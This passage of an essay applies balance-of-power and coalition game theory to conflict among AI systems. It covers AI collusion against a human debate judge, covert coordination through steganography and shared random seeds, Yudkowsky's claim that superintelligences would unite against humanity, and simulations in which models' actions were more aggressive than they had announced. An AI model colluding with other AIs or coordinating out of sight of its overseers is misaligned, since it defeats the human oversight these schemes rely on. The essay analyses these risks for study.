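Even among the large powers, the models show only that a balance of power can work. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) conclude that a balance of power ensures every state's sovereignty in at least one world, which they compare to the frictionless planes in introductory physics.

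*The Balance of Power*, an analysis published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists several ways in which the mechanism can break down:

- some powers are uncertain about the outcome of a war and like taking risks
- some powers are too reluctant to fight
- technology favours attackers
- economies grow
- technical or political obstacles stop powers from changing allies.

Growth may be the most serious of these for AI systems, whose abilities can improve within months. The division into 150, 100 and 50 is especially fragile. If Alice's resources grow by 1 per cent while the others' stay the same, she has 151.5 units to their combined 150. The equal division is safer against growth, because Alice would have to more than double her resources before she could defeat the other two together.

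### Two powers or many

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether more powers make the world safer. Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two centres of power towards many. They reasoned partly that a state with more rivals can give each of them less attention. In a world of two powers, a state can give all its attention to its only rival, but in a world of five, each rival gets a quarter if the state divides its attention evenly. This makes it harder for any one quarrel to turn into an arms race.

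Kenneth Waltz defended the opposite view in the same year. Two great powers watch each other closely and rely mainly on their own efforts. With more powers, it is harder to compare their strength and to judge how well a coalition will hold together. Three powers can split into two opposing camps in three ways, five powers in 15 ways, and seven powers in 63 ways. A power that misjudges which camps will form may start a war it can't win.

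Deutsch and Singer count an international system as stable if it is likely that no state will come to dominate, most states will survive and no large-scale war will break out. A system can meet this standard while one of its states is destroyed, so their view, even if correct, would give an individual AI system little assurance of its own survival.

Data on past disputes are consistent with Waltz's argument but don't confirm it. Gallop reports that military disputes between two states led to war about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for disputes among three and 15 per cent for all those with more than two. But serious disputes are more likely to draw in other states, so the extra states may be a result of the danger as well as a cause. The figures also compare disputes rather than whole international systems, and three states can get into a dispute in a world with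 two dominant powers.

### When three powers can't agree

Gallop shows how the presence of a third power could cause a war even if all three are fully informed and would keep any agreement. In his model, the powers disagree over a single policy that will affect them all. Each can accept a proposed compromise or attack one of the others. If two go to war, the third can join or stay out, and the winner sets the policy.

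Suppose the policy is a number from 0 to 100. Alice wants 0, Bob wants 10 and Carol wants 100. Each loses one point for every unit between the policy and its preference. They are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning a war between two of them and a one-in-three chance in a war among all three. Alice loses another 5 points if it fights, Bob loses 20 and Carol loses 35.

If Alice fights Bob, the policy will be 0 or 10, so she loses 5 points on average, plus 5 from fighting. She will therefore attack Bob if the proposed policy is above 10. If Carol fights Alice, Carol loses 50 points on average, plus 35 from fighting, or 85 in total. Carol will therefore attack Alice if the proposed policy is below 15. No number is both at most 10 and at least 15, so every proposal leads to war.

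Any two of them could have settled without the third. Without Bob, for example, Alice would accept any policy up to 55, because she would lose an average of 55 points by fighting Carol. She and Carol could then agree on anything from 15 to 55. With Bob present, Alice can instead shut Carol out of the decision and fight him, losing little.

A third power can also prevent a war. In the example, Carol doesn't join a war between Alice and Bob, because she would gain about 32 points on average but lose 35 by fighting. If she lost only 30 by fighting, she would join. Alice would then expect to lose about 42 points by attacking Bob, so she would accept a policy of 30, as would the others. Gallop cites the Taiwan Strait as a real case where the threat of third-party intervention makes a compromise acceptable.

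Oddly, Alice attacks the power whose views are closest to hers, because the model lets the winner of a war between two powers set the policy for all three. If Carol could ignore a policy set by a war between Alice and Bob, Alice would have less reason to attack Bob. In an extension where allies fight better together than alone, Gallop finds that a small advantage changes little, but a very large one makes the game similar to a dispute between two sides, and peace returns.

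The kind of dispute also matters. Gallop shows that if three powers are only dividing a good, with full information and reliable agreements, there is always a division that they all prefer to war. AI systems competing for chips or money are in this kind of dispute. A disagreement about a law or technical standard that would bind them all is closer to the situation Gallop models.

### Balancing, combining and bargaining among AI systems

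*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of these problems for AI. It sorts failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where we don't want them to, as when sellers fix prices.

Hammond and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its user wants isn't enough to prevent conflict, because the users may want incompatible things. Two companies' negotiating agents can obey perfectly and still ruin a deal that would have benefited both companies. The survey doesn't predict whether conflict or collusion will be more common among advanced systems.

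Some plans for AI safety depend on AI systems checking each other. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of safety proposals involve several AI systems, including work by Eric Drexler and Geoffrey Irving. In Irving's proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Only one can win, so they gain nothing within the debate by cooperating. If both also want something outside the debate, such as less human supervision, the judge becomes a third player they can join forces against. Hammond and colleagues list collusion in such schemes among the risks that safety researchers need to study.

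Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In his view, people couldn't take part in agreements that depended on the systems' code because they couldn't reliably reason about it.

This argument explains how AI systems might cooperate without people, but not why none of them would prefer a human ally. The four-power example suggests one possible reason: people might control too little to be useful. While people still control a great deal, an AI system about to lose to the others has as much reason to seek human help as Carol has to seek Bob's.

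AI systems could also combine in ways that are hard to detect. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents may develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. They also discuss steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary text. *Colosseum* (2026) examines how to check for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

Evidence from games is mixed on whether AI models side with each other. The models that played So Long Sucker against a person mostly attacked each other, while jurors in Agent Island favoured finalists from their own developer. Neither game gave the models a reason to see people as a separate side with opposing interests.

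A third possibility is that AI systems will bargain, because war is wasteful and they may be better than states at making agreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered whether rival powers might unite by treaty and how advanced AI could help enforce it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could build trust by simulating or inspecting each other, much like the programs in Tennenholtz's games. They also suggest limiting agents' ability to make binding commitments, because an agent that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. If two agents commit to refusing any offer below 60 per cent of a prize, neither can back down and they lose all of it.

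A bargain among AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect anyone who was left out. For example, Alice and Bob could agree to split Carol's resources equally. The case for peace through bargaining is therefore strongest when everyone who could lose from a war takes part and has something to offer.

### How AI conflict would differ from the games

War destroys value, which favours peace, but peace is stable only if the loss uses up the whole gain from forming a coalition. In the odd-one-out game, Alice and Bob together take 1 per round from Carol. If acting against her also destroyed 0.4 of that gain, they would still have 0.6 to share, and no division would satisfy every pair. A peaceful result of zero for everyone would be stable only if the loss reached 1. An attack that destroyed data centres might cause a loss that large. An attacker who took control of the same computers by hacking could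 keep them intact, so the loss might be much smaller.

**Resources may be unequal.** Two copies of the same AI system are equally capable in one sense, but a copy with ten times as many computers can do far more work. If one power has more than half of the total resources, cancellation is less likely because that power can defeat all the others together. Below that level, inequality can make cancellation more likely, as in Wagner's stable distributions. A weak power isn't always the most likely victim, as in the three-way duel.

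**Defence may be easier than attack.** If a defender can hold off an attacker twice its size, Carol's 100 units are enough against Alice and Bob's 200, and she no longer has to rely on Bob's fear of Alice. This advantage could restore the protection that each player has in a two-player game. But defenders need a larger advantage as the number of powers grows. Among five equals, each must be able to hold off the other four together. If technology favours attackers instead, even two equal powers may both want to strike first.

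**Copies may share goals.** Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems and spread the cost of training over millions of copies. If two of three powers run copies of one model with the same goals, they may form a coalition that needs no promises, like the evil team in Blood on the Clocktower. They can also share secret random results without sending messages, by running the same random-number program from the same starting value.

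Shared goals therefore make cancellation less likely for anyone outside the group. Five AI systems with only two sets of goals may amount to two sides, and the larger one may win. But copies of the same system that work for rival companies may have conflicting instructions, and a shared origin doesn't guarantee teamwork, as the three copies of Kimi K2 showed in So Long Sucker.

**Commitments may be verifiable.** AI systems might let each other inspect their code, whereas states can't inspect the intentions of each other's leaders. This favours peace if all the powers can join an agreement and check that the others are following it, but if only two can, it gives those two an advantage over the rest. Outside a simple game, inspection is less reliable because a system could show its rivals one program and secretly run another elsewhere.

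**There may be no fixed end or single winner.** Unlike partners in So Long Sucker, AI systems could share their gains indefinitely, so their coalitions might last longer. A lasting coalition is dangerous for outsiders, but a general settlement is also easier to keep when there is no final round in which betrayal is safe. Pure kingmaking should be rarer too, because a weak power that survives still has something to lose. A destroyed power, however, cannot recover its losses in later rounds.

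### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's simulations, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, are closer to real conflict in some ways. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The models led fictional states with Cold War features. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took more risks.

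On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

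Some of the games had a deadline, and the results depended heavily on it. The table leaves out the games between copies:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

With so few games, a change as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about one time in sixteen if deadlines made no difference. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one record of wins and losses as a measure of general strategic ability.

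In the simulations reported in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), equally capable models did little to hold each other in check. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a model did so. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

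The models' announcements would also have been a poor guide for a potential ally. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, so an ally might have come to trust them. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, most of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

But every game had only two sides, so no model could look for an ally, divide the gains from a victory or decide which of two rivals would win. The results therefore can't show whether coalitions would form or whether a balance of power would protect their victims. The results also can't separate the models' own tendencies from their assigned roles, since one of the two leaders was designed to be a risk-taker.

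In more than 300 turns of Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. If AI systems behaved like this in a conflict among several powers, Carol would never give Alice 50 units to protect herself from Bob. But each of Payne's models had only one opponent, so a concession could only strengthen that opponent. The models never had the choice Carol has in the three-power game, where she gives up resources to make Alice strong enough to hold Bob back.
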